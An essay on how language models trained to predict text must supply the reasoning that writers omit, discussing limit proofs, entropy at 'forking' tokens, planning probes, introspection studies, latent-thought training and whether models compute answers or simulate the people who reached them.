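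This 7 has a shortcut. In a proof that x² tends to a², with a positive and x again kept within 1 of a, the number is always 2a + 1. That gives 7 for a = 3 and 5 for a = 2, and Millersville University's lecture notes *Limits* (2020) work through the second case. A model that has seen enough of these exercises can learn the rule and skip the factoring. Other limits need more work. The same notes prove that (x² + 11)/(x + 3) tends to 3 as x tends to 2, with δ as the smaller of 1 and 2ε. To find the 2 in 2ε, the author subtracts 3 from the fraction, factors the new numerator into (x − 1)(x − 2), shows that |x − 1| is below 2 and 1/(x + 3) is below 1/4, and multiplies these bounds to get 1/2. A model predicting the finished proof has to supply the 2 before any of those steps appears.

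Nobody can calculate the 1 in min(1, ε/7) from the problem. Any positive number r would work in its place and give δ = min(r, ε/(6 + r)), so choosing 2 leads to ε/8 and choosing 1/2 leads to ε/6.5. Authors usually pick 1 because it is simple, but *The Proof Is In The Pudding*, a University of Washington handout for computing students, uses 0.99 in a similar proof. Once the 1 is written, a predictor can calculate the 7. Before that, it can learn that 1 is the usual choice, but thinking harder about limits will not remove the remaining uncertainty.

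The Washington handout also includes a failed attempt. Applied to the example here, rearranging |x − 3| × |x + 3| < ε suggests choosing δ = ε/|x + 3|. But one δ has to work for every nearby x, so it cannot depend on x. The handout compares the mistake to writing a computer function that uses a variable from outside its scope. The failure explains why the author next restricts x, so that a fixed number can replace |x + 3|. A predictor that has read about the failure has good reason to expect this restriction, which appears without explanation in the published proof.

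### Why authors leave it out

Mathematicians omit this material on purpose. According to the Washington handout, none of the work of finding δ belongs in the proof, and readers of a well-written proof should often wonder how the author thought of something. The Scientific American blog column *The Subterfuge of Epsilon and Delta* says that "When we write the proof, we obscure our thought process". Mathematicians also omit steps to save space, since a proof with every step written out can be many times longer.

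*What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (Gowers, 2022) describes a project to find a finite set of moves that can generate every proof a human would judge to be motivated. Such proofs contain no "rabbits", steps that seem to come from nowhere. One clear example for Gowers is a step that satisfies "there exists" with an expression that is not in any sense present in the problem so far. The ε/7 is such an expression, because there is no 7 in the problem.

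Some authors do show where δ comes from. Lecture notes from Dartmouth say that after "Let ε > 0 be given" the writer can either work backward to find a suitable δ or announce one and then check it. Working backward shows more of the reasoning because the derivation comes before the number, but the writer still has to choose an approach. The Dartmouth proof that x² tends to 4 begins by separating the values of x above 2 from those below, whereas the Millersville proof of the same fact begins by factoring x² − 4. Both approaches work, and a predictor given only the problem cannot determine which one the writer will use.

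In research, these choices take up much of the effort. Gowers (2023) explains that to prove that P implies Q, a mathematician often looks for a statement R that follows from P and leads to Q. If there are several candidates, the mathematician has to decide which to try first, and then keep judging whether to switch to another. The finished proof normally contains only the R that worked. A computer's search trace can include the rejected candidates, as the Countdown searches did, but it may still omit the reason for trying one operation before another.

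### Training on the same steps in a different order

In *Next-Token Prediction Task Assumes Optimal Data Ordering for LLM Training*, An, Imani and colleagues (2024) tested how much the order of steps matters to a model. They illustrated the problem with a proof that x² + 4x + 5 is always positive. A textbook author might rewrite the expression as x² + 4x + 4 + 1, then as (x + 2)² + 1, and only then point out that a square is never negative. Splitting the 5 into 4 + 1 looks odd unless the reader already knows that a square is coming. If the fact about squares comes first, both rewritings are easier to predict.

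One experiment used theorems in propositional logic, with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. One model trained on 20,000 proofs in which every earlier step helps produce the next, and another trained on the same proofs with the steps reversed. The researchers report that the first model's success rate was 11 percent higher. They give two reasons. A model cannot look ahead for help with the step it is predicting, and a misleading order encourages it to learn false dependencies, as if the last step produced the ones before it. Authors rarely reverse a whole proof, so the effect on ordinary mathematical writing could be smaller.

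An and colleagues also searched the first two chapters of a graduate analysis textbook for proofs where the key insight comes after the steps that prepare for it. They report this problem in 17.3% of the nontrivial proofs. Their own counts don't quite match, since they list nine cases among 57 theorems, or 15.8%, but either figure is about one proof in six.

### Where a chain of thought branches

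If it is hard to predict which step comes next but easy to predict the text of the step once it is chosen, a model's uncertainty should be concentrated in a few places. Entropy measures that uncertainty as the average loss the model would have on the next token if its own probabilities were exactly right.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens written by Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model was solving problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. About half the tokens (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The paper doesn't give the base of its logarithms, but if they are natural, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693, and most tokens were much more predictable than that.

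The most uncertain tokens were often words that set the direction of the argument, such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since". The least uncertain were mostly the ends of words, fragments of code and parts of formulas. Wang and colleagues call the uncertain ones forking tokens, because different choices there lead to different lines of reasoning.

The model's choices at the forks seem to involve more than synonyms, although some of this uncertainty may be between words like "thus" and "so", which can be equally likely and lead to the same next step. Wang and colleagues tested whether the forks mattered by changing the model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it chooses less probable tokens. Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt its AIME scores much more than lowering it everywhere else. Raising it at the forks gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which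 could produce nonsense. If the model were only choosing between synonyms, its choices at the forks should have made little difference.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that led to correct answers. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 7.71 points higher on the 2024 AIME and 11.04 points higher on the 2025 AIME when it learned only from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy than when it learned from all of them. The two methods did about equally well with the 8-billion-parameter model. Learning only from the other 80% of tokens markedly reduced performance.

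These results support the idea that much of the uncertainty in a worked argument is about which step to take. But low entropy doesn't mean that a token took little work. A model that calculates the 7 internally before writing "ε/7" will be almost certain of it, so the token will have low entropy, like the end of a word. The results also come from text that the model wrote itself. The model would probably be uncertain in more places in human text, because the author knew things that are not on the page.

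### How far ahead a model looks

A model that writes "suppose" might already have a plan for the rest of the argument, or it might be working the argument out one step at a time. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for such plans in two models as the models wrote chains of thought. One was Qwen3-32B as released, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained on the same tasks to make its reasoning as steady and direct as possible. At each token, they used a probe of the model's activations to try to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the chain and the final answer.

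The 12 tasks fell into three groups: questions about common sense, general knowledge or a passage of text; mathematics or logic problems in ordinary language; and three artificial puzzles that have to be solved in many small steps. One of these puzzles gives a list of digits and asks whether a certain digit appears an even or an odd number of times. The models counted through the list in writing. Just after the specially trained model had processed the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, about the same as a coin toss. Just after the last digit, the probability was 0.97. Although the last digit was in the question from the start, the probe's results showed no sign that the model had used it before reaching it in the written count.

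Another puzzle, similar to the road map from node 5 to node 31, lists one-way connections that form either one large loop or two smaller ones. The model has to determine whether two points are on the same loop. The probe could identify the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

The probe could also predict the coming text only a short way ahead. For the specially trained model, its top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens. Accuracy then fell, except on puzzles whose solutions follow a regular pattern. The probe was also poor at predicting how long a chain would be. It did well on digit counting, but there the solution's length depends on the length of the list, which is available to the model from the start.

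Xu and colleagues also tested whether they could predict a whole chain's correctness from a few uncertain tokens. They scored each of Qwen3-32B's chains by the model's average loss on its tokens, then measured how well the scores separated correct chains from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Averaging over the whole chain gave 0.72. Averaging over only the 100 least expected tokens gave 0.78, even though the mean chain length was more than 7,000 tokens. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that most of the text is routine and a small number of choices matter a great deal.

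A written chain of thought need not contain all the computation behind an answer. A probe can miss a plan, and a short horizon in these tasks doesn't rule out longer planning in others, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line. Even among these tasks, the results differed for questions about common sense and general knowledge, where the probe could often detect a rough answer in the first few tokens, before the model had written any real reasoning. These early signals were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply at once, and Xu and colleagues attribute them to pattern matching.

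### Whether people can report their own reasoning

Unlike a tidied-up proof, many texts claim to describe how someone thought. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust these accounts.

Ericsson and Simon argue in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people who think aloud can report what they are attending to, the contents of short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items at a time. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might mention 7 times 45, the carried 3, the intermediate result 315 and finally 765. But someone adding 3 and 4 can report only the 7, because they retrieve the sum from long-term memory without intermediate steps.

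With practice, people perform more steps automatically. These steps typically become about ten times faster, and people cannot report the intermediate results because they no longer pass through short-term memory. An expert may therefore leave out more than a beginner would, even when trying to report everything. The Scientific American columnist remembers that finding δ felt like magic in high school, but can now work it out very quickly by looking at the coefficients and exponents. When thinking aloud, the columnist might give the answer without mentioning a bound on x + 3.

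Ericsson and Simon expect thinking aloud to slow people down slightly without changing how they solve the problem. Asking people for reasons is riskier because they may never have attended to the cause of what they did, and then have to infer it. Leading questions make this worse, so someone who answers "yes" when asked whether they used a particular subgoal gives weaker evidence than someone who mentions it unprompted while working.

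*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects cases in which people misidentified the cause of their own behavior. In a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had shown to be no help. All of them said that the twirling weight had helped them and that the swinging cord had played no part.

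In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another study, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They gave reasons such as that their mother used it.

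Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice. Their explanations are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. Nisbett and Wilson mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the studies don't show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life. They note that Maier's puzzle was spatial, which may make the thinking used to solve it especially hard to put into words.

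Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute between these two pairs of authors as typical of the polarised positions on introspection. Both pairs agree that people asked for a reason may construct one instead of remembering it, but they disagree about how much people can report. Ericsson and Simon trust a running account of intermediate results much more than a later explanation, which suggests that written calculations are better records of thinking than written motives.

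The shoppers gave reasons that left out what had influenced them, as did the person in the road puzzle who chose node 17 "because it looked pleasant". According to Ericsson and Simon's summary, people in Nisbett and Wilson's studies identified the causes of their own behaviour no more accurately than observers did. A model could therefore learn from such accounts to write convincing reasons without learning what caused the choices.

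## Omitted reasoning: what a predictor gains by computing the missing steps

Someone who answers the road puzzle with just "17" may have traced the roads backward from the goal, traced them forward from the start, or guessed. To predict the answer well, a model has to account for every line of thought the writer might have followed and what the writer would have written after each.

### Adding up the possible thoughts

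Let c be the text so far, x the text that comes next, and z a line of thought that the writer may have had but did not write down. The probability of x is then

p(x | c) = Σ p(z | c) × p(x | z, c)

where the sum runs over all possible thoughts z. For each thought, the formula multiplies the probability that a writer in this situation would think it by the probability that a writer who thought it would go on to write x. Statisticians call z a latent variable, because it affects the data but never appears there. The formula gives the total that a perfect predictor would reach. It does not require the predictor to list the thoughts one by one.

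Suppose that nine in ten writers find the right road from node 5 and the rest split evenly between the two wrong ones. The thoughts that lead to 17 then have a combined probability of 0.9, whichever direction the writers traced the roads. The best prediction gives 17 a probability of 90% and the other two nodes 5% each, and its average loss is 0.57 bits. Giving all three neighbours equal probability has a loss of 1.58 bits, so working out the route reduces the loss by about one bit. But a model that solved the puzzle and gave 17 a probability of 99.9% would average 1.10 bits, because the loss depends on what writers actually write, including their mistakes.

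The remaining 0.57 bits come from uncertainty about the writer, so further computation on the road map can't remove them. The model saves the other bit by using the list of roads to compute where each path leads, which requires no additional information.

### What lookahead saves on each record

If the planner always finds the right road, the four records of the puzzle are easy to compare. The figures below assume that the predictor makes single lookups perfectly, and they exclude ordinary words such as "is reached from".

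| Record | Loss without lookahead | Loss with lookahead | Where the saving falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search trace | almost 0 | almost 0 | nowhere |
| Tidy route: "17, 8, 31" | 1.58 bits | almost 0 | on the first number |
| Bare answer: "17" | 1.58 bits | almost 0 | on the only number |
| "17, because it looked pleasant" | 1.58 bits, plus the cost of the excuse | the cost of the excuse | on the number |

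The 1.58 bits are log₂(3), for three equally likely neighbours. With twelve paths the figure would be 3.58 bits. Longer paths make the search more work but don't change the figure. The gain from computing missing reasoning depends on how many alternatives the reasoning rules out, so even a long deliberation between two options yields at most one bit on average.

### How easy tokens hide the failure at the first

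On a tidy route with ten numbers after the start, a model that guesses the first number and looks up the rest gets 93% of them right in training, with an average loss of only 0.16 bits per number. When it writes the route alone, it succeeds one time in three, because a wrong first number leads it down the wrong path.

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the easy numbers also help cause the failure. Predicting the later numbers of the route could teach a network the backward search in stages, first to find that 8 leads into 31 and then that 17 leads into 8. But teacher-forcing shows the network the correct 17 before it has to predict 8, so it can follow the road from 17 to 8 and ignore the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

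Once the shortcut has brought the loss on the later numbers close to zero, those numbers provide almost no training signal. Learning the search can then lower the loss only on the first number, and only if the whole search works. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) calls the first number an "indecipherable" token, meaning one that gets too little training signal for the model to learn it. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that more data would not help, because the shortcut would fit the later numbers equally well in an infinite dataset. In their experiments, both transformers and Mamba, a network with a different architecture, failed in this way.

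Later work makes the failure look less fundamental. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* showed that networks can learn altered versions of the puzzle with teacher-forcing. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, blames excess supervision and presents several ways for ordinary language models to solve the puzzle. He argues that the puzzle is difficult because it is so minimal that a network can't break it into smaller tasks.

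Ordinary writing is also less extreme than the task in Bachmann and Nagarajan's paper. According to an FAQ about the paper, the striking failure needs paths that never branch, while language branches all the time. After the first step of a real argument there are usually several ways to continue, so some knowledge of the plan still helps a model predict the later words. Milder cases of masking still seem likely. In the published limit proof, the 7 in "ε/7" comes before the line that derives it, "|x + 3| < 7". A model predicting that line can copy the 7 from above, so a line that might have taught it to find the bound teaches it to copy instead.

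### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that the missing computation can be very large. He supposes that the internet contains a list whose entries each give the product of two primes, then the first prime, then the second. The person who made the list chose the primes and multiplied them, but the predictor sees the product first and has to factor it.

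For example, an entry might read "8051, 83, 97". If the smaller prime always comes first, it must be one of the 24 primes below 90, and a model that guesses uniformly among them has a loss of 4.58 bits. A model that can factor 8,051 avoids all of that loss. After 83, it only has to divide 8,051 by 83 to get 97.

If the writer had put the primes before their product, nobody could have predicted the primes, but the product would have followed by multiplication. By the chain rule of probability, an ideal predictor has the same total loss in either order. A predictor too limited to factor the product has a higher total loss when the product comes first, because it incurs loss on the product and then more loss on the factors, which the product already determines.

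Yudkowsky's other examples include the results sections of scientific papers, news stories about events that no one could have foreseen, and lists of hashes, each followed by the text it was computed from. A hash is a scrambled version of a text that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. People also make mistakes without trying, but a predictor has to know which mistake a particular person will make. Someone asked to invent words can say "mongo" without effort, but a mind that gave "mongo" a 20% chance in advance would have to know that person extraordinarily well. Yudkowsky concludes that a predictor sometimes needs to be more intelligent than the writer.

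These examples fit the latent-variable formula in different ways. The product determines its factors, so the predictor only has to compute them. When predicting a results section, a model mostly lacks the outcome of an experiment. Knowing the field can help it narrow the possibilities, but it cannot deduce a measurement that depended on the world. The earlier text may contain almost no evidence of the unwritten thought behind the invented word, in which case even a perfect predictor would have to spread its probability over a huge number of sounds.

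### The name on the detective's last page

Ilya Sutskever gave a more familiar example in a conversation with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, recorded the day after GPT-4 launched (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023). In the edited transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he uses a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues to illustrate his view that good prediction requires understanding. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and names the criminal. To predict that name, a model has to make sense of the clues.

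With eight equally likely suspects, the loss on the culprit's name is three bits. Suppose a careful reader can give one suspect a 60% chance, is right that often, and divides the rest equally among the other seven. The average loss falls to about 2.1 bits. Following the plot therefore lowers the loss on that word by about 0.9 bits, though it also helps predict many earlier words, such as the name of the person who looks nervous when the letter turns up.

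The detective novel example is imperfect. The author usually decides who did it and then plants the clues, so a predictor that reasons from clues to culprit reproduces the detective's reasoning rather than the author's. It could also do well by knowing that the obvious suspect is seldom guilty in this genre. A famous novel may occur many times in the training data, along with reviews that reveal the ending, and the model can then recall the name. If the detective explains the solution before naming the culprit, the reasoning is already written out and the name is easy to predict.

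Sutskever generalizes from this kind of case to dispute the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that next-token prediction might only help machines match human performance.

### What nobody can compute stays unpredicted

If the two primes are 300 digits long, the entry is just as easy to write, since a computer multiplies them instantly. But guessing the first prime from the product now adds about 987 bits to the loss. Factoring this product would reduce the training loss far more than factoring 8,051 would, but there is no known practical way to do it. A model trained on such lists will learn their layout and that primes of this size never end in an even digit or a 5, but it will barely reduce the rest of the loss.

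A long reply to Yudkowsky's essay argues from this gap between what the loss would reward and what a system does. Its author agrees that predicting text can take more than human intelligence, but rejects the essay's final move from the difficulty of the task to conclusions about how models think. Human brains also predict their sensory input. Predicting it perfectly could also take more than human intelligence, since it can include readings from a particle collider, yet people remain far from perfect at it. Both brains and language models have limited resources for reducing their errors, so the reply recommends comparing those limits and the designs of the two systems.

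On this view, a limited predictor would be foolish to spend much effort on "mongo". The reply applies the same reasoning to human errors. Random errors, like lottery numbers, are not worth trying to predict, but the simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that causes them.

Another commenter imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which makes the game harder in one sense than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random still wins a third of the time. It would be odd to say that player had succeeded at a very hard task.

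In the discussion, Yudkowsky settled on the narrower claim that being as capable as a human is not enough to solve the prediction task. One reviewer accused him of swapping a bold claim for a safe one. Another defended him, saying the essay is about which way training pushes a model that is already roughly as capable as a person. On some parts of the task, training plainly still pushes such a model to become more capable.

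That defence holds up, and so does most of the long reply, because training can reward greater ability even when the model barely improves. Whether a network learns a rewarded computation depends on whether the computation fits into its layers and whether gradient descent can reach it through small improvements. Some small improvements are possible in factoring, since a network that learns to test for division by 3 already does better on some entries. There are none in reversing a good hash, because a nearly correct guess at the original text produces a completely different hash.

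The commenter with the rock paper scissors example also asks where a model does its most useful thinking. The model might think in order to predict what a person would say, as it must to name the murderer. Or its useful results might come from predicting the steps a person would write, which lead to good conclusions for the same reasons they do when people take them. To test this, one could ask a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and separately to predict the words of a person reasoning step by step about the same story. If the predicted reasoning reaches a better forecast, a good part of the model's ability comes from reproducing worked reasoning.

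The commenter expects each method to do better in some respects. Direct prediction can use what the model has learned from more news stories than any person has read, while imitated reasoning can use human methods. A perfect predictor would not need the human steps, but real models are far from perfect, so the commenter considers the question empirical.

### Letting a model think between words

One way to measure how much a model misses is to give it the missing thoughts and see whether it predicts better. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to write a short thought after every token of ordinary text. They continued its training mainly on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages.

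At each position, the model writes several alternative thoughts, using only the text up to that point. It then predicts the next few tokens of the real text after each thought. A small additional network sets the weights for combining this prediction with the one the model makes without thinking. Reinforcement learning makes a thought more likely in future if it gave the real continuation a higher probability than the alternatives did on average, so no one has to label good thoughts.

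On average, the thoughts hardly improved the prediction of an arbitrary token. Difficult tokens benefited disproportionately, and in the example that Zelikman and colleagues examined, the gains tended to come where it helped to recall something, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In a passage about magnesium nitride, the model began to write out the reaction between magnesium and nitrogen in its thought, and could then more easily predict that the compound forms when the metal is heated. The researchers had expected this pattern, and they conjecture that additional thought makes little or no difference for most online text.

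The training also improved the model's direct answers to questions it had not trained on. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it rose from 36.3% to 47.2%. Longer thoughts gave larger gains. Training on C4, a broader collection of web pages, raised the scores to only 8.1% and 42.6%, which fits the idea that technical pages contain more places where thinking helps.

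A thought adds computation as well as content, and either could explain the gains. Zelikman and colleagues compare their results with earlier work in which each token came with a single "pause" token and no written thought. Pausing raised CommonsenseQA accuracy from 26.9% to 28.8% and lowered accuracy on GSM8K. This suggests that the content matters, but the comparison is rough because the earlier team also trained on the test tasks. All of these scores are very low by the standards of later models, and these results don't show that the pattern across tokens would hold for a much stronger model.

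Zelikman and colleagues point out that in principle their method has no advantage over an optimal language model, which already gives each token the probability that the latent-variable formula assigns to it. Writing out a thought cannot improve on that probability, so any gain measures how far the actual model falls short of optimal.

### Training on thoughts that another model supplies

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, used the thoughts as training material. They describe web text as the compressed result of a longer thought process and try to restore what the compression removed. They cut 480 million tokens of mathematical web pages into passages of about eight sentences. GPT-4o-mini, a much more capable model from OpenAI, read each passage along with the three before it and wrote down the background knowledge and reasoning that could have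 led to that passage.

The model in training was TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. For a random half of the passages the thought came before the text, so that TinyLlama learned to use thoughts. For the others it came afterwards, so that TinyLlama learned to infer thoughts from text. Every version of the experiment had a budget of 8 billion training tokens, and the researchers then tested each model on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems:

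| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.74% | 5.76% |
| 8 billion different tokens of the same kind | 11.18% | 13.27% |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini with reasoning added | 19.36% | 21.08% |
| The original text with separate thoughts | 25.38% | 33.59% |

The third row is the most important comparison for the fourth, because GPT-4o-mini knows far more mathematics than TinyLlama and anything it writes may help. The paraphrases also contained reasoning by GPT-4o-mini, yet the model with separate thoughts did better. In a further test, the researchers mixed the thoughts with unrelated passages, and the scores fell to 22.38% and 20.17%. Much of the benefit on GSM8K therefore seems to depend on pairing each thought with the text it explains. But both tests measure how well a model solves problems when it may write out its reasoning, not how well it predicts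 text.

Letting the thought-writer see the passage also creates a problem, because its thoughts can give the answer away. In the road puzzle, a thought-writer that has seen the 17 could write "the answer will be 17" in front of it, and the prediction would then be perfect without any reasoning.

A second experiment by Ruan and colleagues handles this by scoring each thought as

w = p(z | c) × p(x | z, c) / q(z | x, c)

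The numerator is one term of the latent-variable sum. The denominator, q, is the probability that the thought-writer produces this thought after seeing the text. Suppose the thought-writer always produces the same thought for a given text, so q is 1. A model without lookahead would have written the thought "the answer will be 17" unaided with probability 1/3, so w is 1/3 and the loss is 1.58 bits. The thought-writer has only moved the loss from the answer to the thought. For the thought "31 is reached from 8, 8 from 17, 17 from 5", a model that can do lookups would have written each step unaided with probability close to 1, so w is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. The score therefore favours reasoning that a model could have produced without seeing the answer.

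The researchers first trained TinyLlama on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts for 240 million tokens of text. TinyLlama then wrote four thoughts for each passage in a separate collection of 1.92 billion tokens, and the researchers chose one at random with probability proportional to its score. They retrained the original TinyLlama on the passages and chosen thoughts, then used the new model to write the next set. Accuracy on MATH improved for three rounds and stayed above that of models trained on the raw text alone. The score-based estimate of how well the model predicts unseen text improved through the fourth round. Results improved further when the model wrote more thoughts to choose from. On GSM8K, accuracy fell over the rounds unless the model had additional training on that kind of problem, perhaps because training on so much mathematics had made it worse at ordinary language.

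### A test on ordinary web pages

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether latent thoughts lower prediction loss on general web pages. It reports that Ruan and colleagues had not found a reduction on mathematical web text. The paper's main model had 300 million parameters and was trained from scratch on 200 million tokens from 164,000 documents. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, generated the additional text.

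To create the latent thoughts, the researchers cut each document at up to 32 points. At each cut, Llama read everything before and after it and wrote a rationale leading from the first part to the second. These rationales averaged 424 tokens each and turned a web page into a very long "megadoc". The researchers then measured the model's loss on unseen web pages with no thoughts inserted.

Two versions of the training data controlled for the benefit of training on any text Llama writes. One contained 32 separate rephrasings of each document, and the other joined those rephrasings and the original into one long document. The loss was 3.55 when training only on real text. It fell to 3.41 with separate rephrasings, and was a further 0.07 lower with latent thoughts. If these are natural-logarithm units, as is usual, latent thoughts improved on real text alone by about 0.3 bits per token.

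Kim and colleagues also estimate that matching the gains with real text alone would have taken 1.48 times as much of it for separate rephrasings, 1.64 times for joined rephrasings and 1.80 times for latent thoughts. Most of the benefit therefore came without any attempt to restore missing reasoning. Some of the rest came from longer training, because the model could take about five times as many steps on the long documents before it began to overfit. With the training settings that suited separate rephrasings, the long documents still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of insertions.

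Llama also learned from far more text than the small model did, so its rationales may have passed on knowledge that the 200 million tokens do not contain. Kim and colleagues say this worries them more for latent thoughts than for rephrasing. They doubt it is the whole explanation, partly because the improvements were bigger with a model five times larger, and so closer to Llama in ability. They also cite studies in which models improved by training on text they had generated themselves. Neither point separates the effect of restored reasoning from that of added facts in their own experiment.

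### Why written thoughts are weak evidence of silent ones

If anything, the Quiet-STaR result suggests that language models don't work out the missing steps internally. If Mistral 7B had already computed the useful steps within a single pass, writing them down would have added little, and the difficult tokens would not have become easier to predict. The small average gain doesn't settle the matter, because the model may have computed the necessary steps internally for most tokens, or most tokens may have needed none.

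A written thought also gives the model more serial computation than it has when it predicts immediately, so it might find the route through a long road map with a written thought but not in a single pass. In the experiments where another model wrote the thoughts, that other model did some of the work, and it could see the continuation.

The model that Kim and colleagues trained is a closer case, since it had a lower loss even when predicting ordinary pages with no inserted reasoning. It may have learned to do some of that reasoning without writing it out, or it may equally have picked up facts and phrasing from Llama. Either could lower the average loss, so the result doesn't show which happened.

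## Computing the answer versus simulating the person who reached it

A model that gives 17 a high probability has recovered the road planner's conclusion, but its low loss does not reveal how. There are four ways it could have done it:

- Recall: the model has met this map with its answer and repeats the answer.
- A statistical shortcut: the model relies on something that tends to accompany the answer but has nothing to do with the route. Three roads leave node 5 in the list, and 5→17 comes last. If whoever writes these puzzles usually puts the right road last, a model can pick 17 without tracing anything.
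- Independent computation: the model works out the route by its own method. The planner worked backward from 31, but a network could follow all three paths forward at once and keep the one that ends there.
- Simulation: the model goes through the planner's own steps, including the planner's limits and mistakes. If the planner loses track after four roads, the model's search does too, and it goes wrong on the same maps.

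Only simulation reproduces the hidden reasoner, but a correct answer can't show whether a model is simulating, because computing the route independently also gives 17. Mistakes can be more informative, but not all are. In the earlier case where one writer in ten goes wrong at random, a model that computes the route and allows for such slips has the lowest possible loss, 0.57 bits, without simulating anybody. If every writer who goes wrong instead picks the lowest-numbered neighbour, node 2, a model that has learned this habit can lower its average loss to 0.47 bits. If the slips also happen only on certain maps, a model that can tell which maps confuse people can remove nearly all the remaining loss.

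### From omitted steps to an inner planner

The argument that missing steps produce a simulated planner inside the network is easier to judge one premise at a time:

1. A person planned something, and the planning determined the words of a text that leaves the planning out.
2. A model that predicts those words better has a lower loss, so training rewards better prediction.
3. To predict the words well enough, the model has to recover what the planning settled, such as which road leads to 31.
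4. To recover that, the model has to run the planning itself.
5. A model that runs a person's planning contains a simulation of that person as a planner.

The first two premises are secure for any text that somebody planned. The third holds once recall and shortcuts are no longer enough. The fifth is nearly true by definition, although a simulation of how someone chose one road could leave out everything else about them.

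The argument depends mostly on its fourth premise, which is false as stated. Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors is a counterexample, because repeating the writer's multiplication would not help a model find the factors. Similarly, a model can get the author's 7 in the limit proof from the rule 2a + 1, without bounding anything.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, completes "36 + 59 =" and found independent computation inside it. They built a more interpretable substitute for parts of the network, mapped which internal features influenced which others, and changed some of those features in the original network to check the map.

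The model adds along two paths at the same time. One path estimates the sum. The other uses only the final digits and computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

A schoolchild adds 6 and 9, writes down the 5, carries the 1 and adds it to 3 and 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described this schoolbook method. It could learn what people say about carrying from the many explanations of addition in its training text. The text also contains many sums with no working, and for those, any method that gets the digits right lowers the loss.

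The final-digit features also respond when the writer was probably not doing addition. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so its 36th volume came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. In a citation to that volume, the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 helps the model predict the last digit of the year. The writer most likely copied the year from the article, so there would be no calculation for the model to simulate.

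The researchers concede that their method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so addition may be unusually easy to analyze. The person doing the addition also hardly matters, because everyone who adds correctly gets 95.

### Predicting someone's characteristic mistakes

The best argument for simulation is that some people make systematic errors. Suppose a pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column. For 52 − 17 the pupil writes 45, because 7 − 2 is 5 and 5 − 1 is 4, and for 61 − 28 the pupil writes 47. A model that runs the pupil's procedure will predict every answer correctly, even for sums that weren't in its training data, while a model that computes the true answers, 35 and 33, and allows for some random error will predict this pupil badly.

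But a model could get the same predictions another way. Whenever a two-digit sum needs borrowing, the pupil's answer equals the correct answer plus twice the gap between the final digits. For the first sum that gives 35 + 2 × 5 = 45, and for the second it gives 33 + 2 × 7 = 47. The model could therefore predict every mistake by subtracting correctly and adding twice that gap, without taking the pupil's steps, so even perfect predictions wouldn't show which method it uses.

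The argument regains some strength when the mistakes are more varied. To predict a chess player who overlooks long diagonal moves, panics when short of time and overvalues knights, a model that computes the best move would need a separate correction for each habit, and more for how the habits combine. Representing how the player looks at the board might produce all those errors together and take up less of the network, in which case training would favour something close to simulation. But the model also needs enough evidence about the person, and most writers appear only briefly in the training text, so it is more likely to learn how a kind of person goes wrong than how one individual does.

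### Two statements of the simulation view

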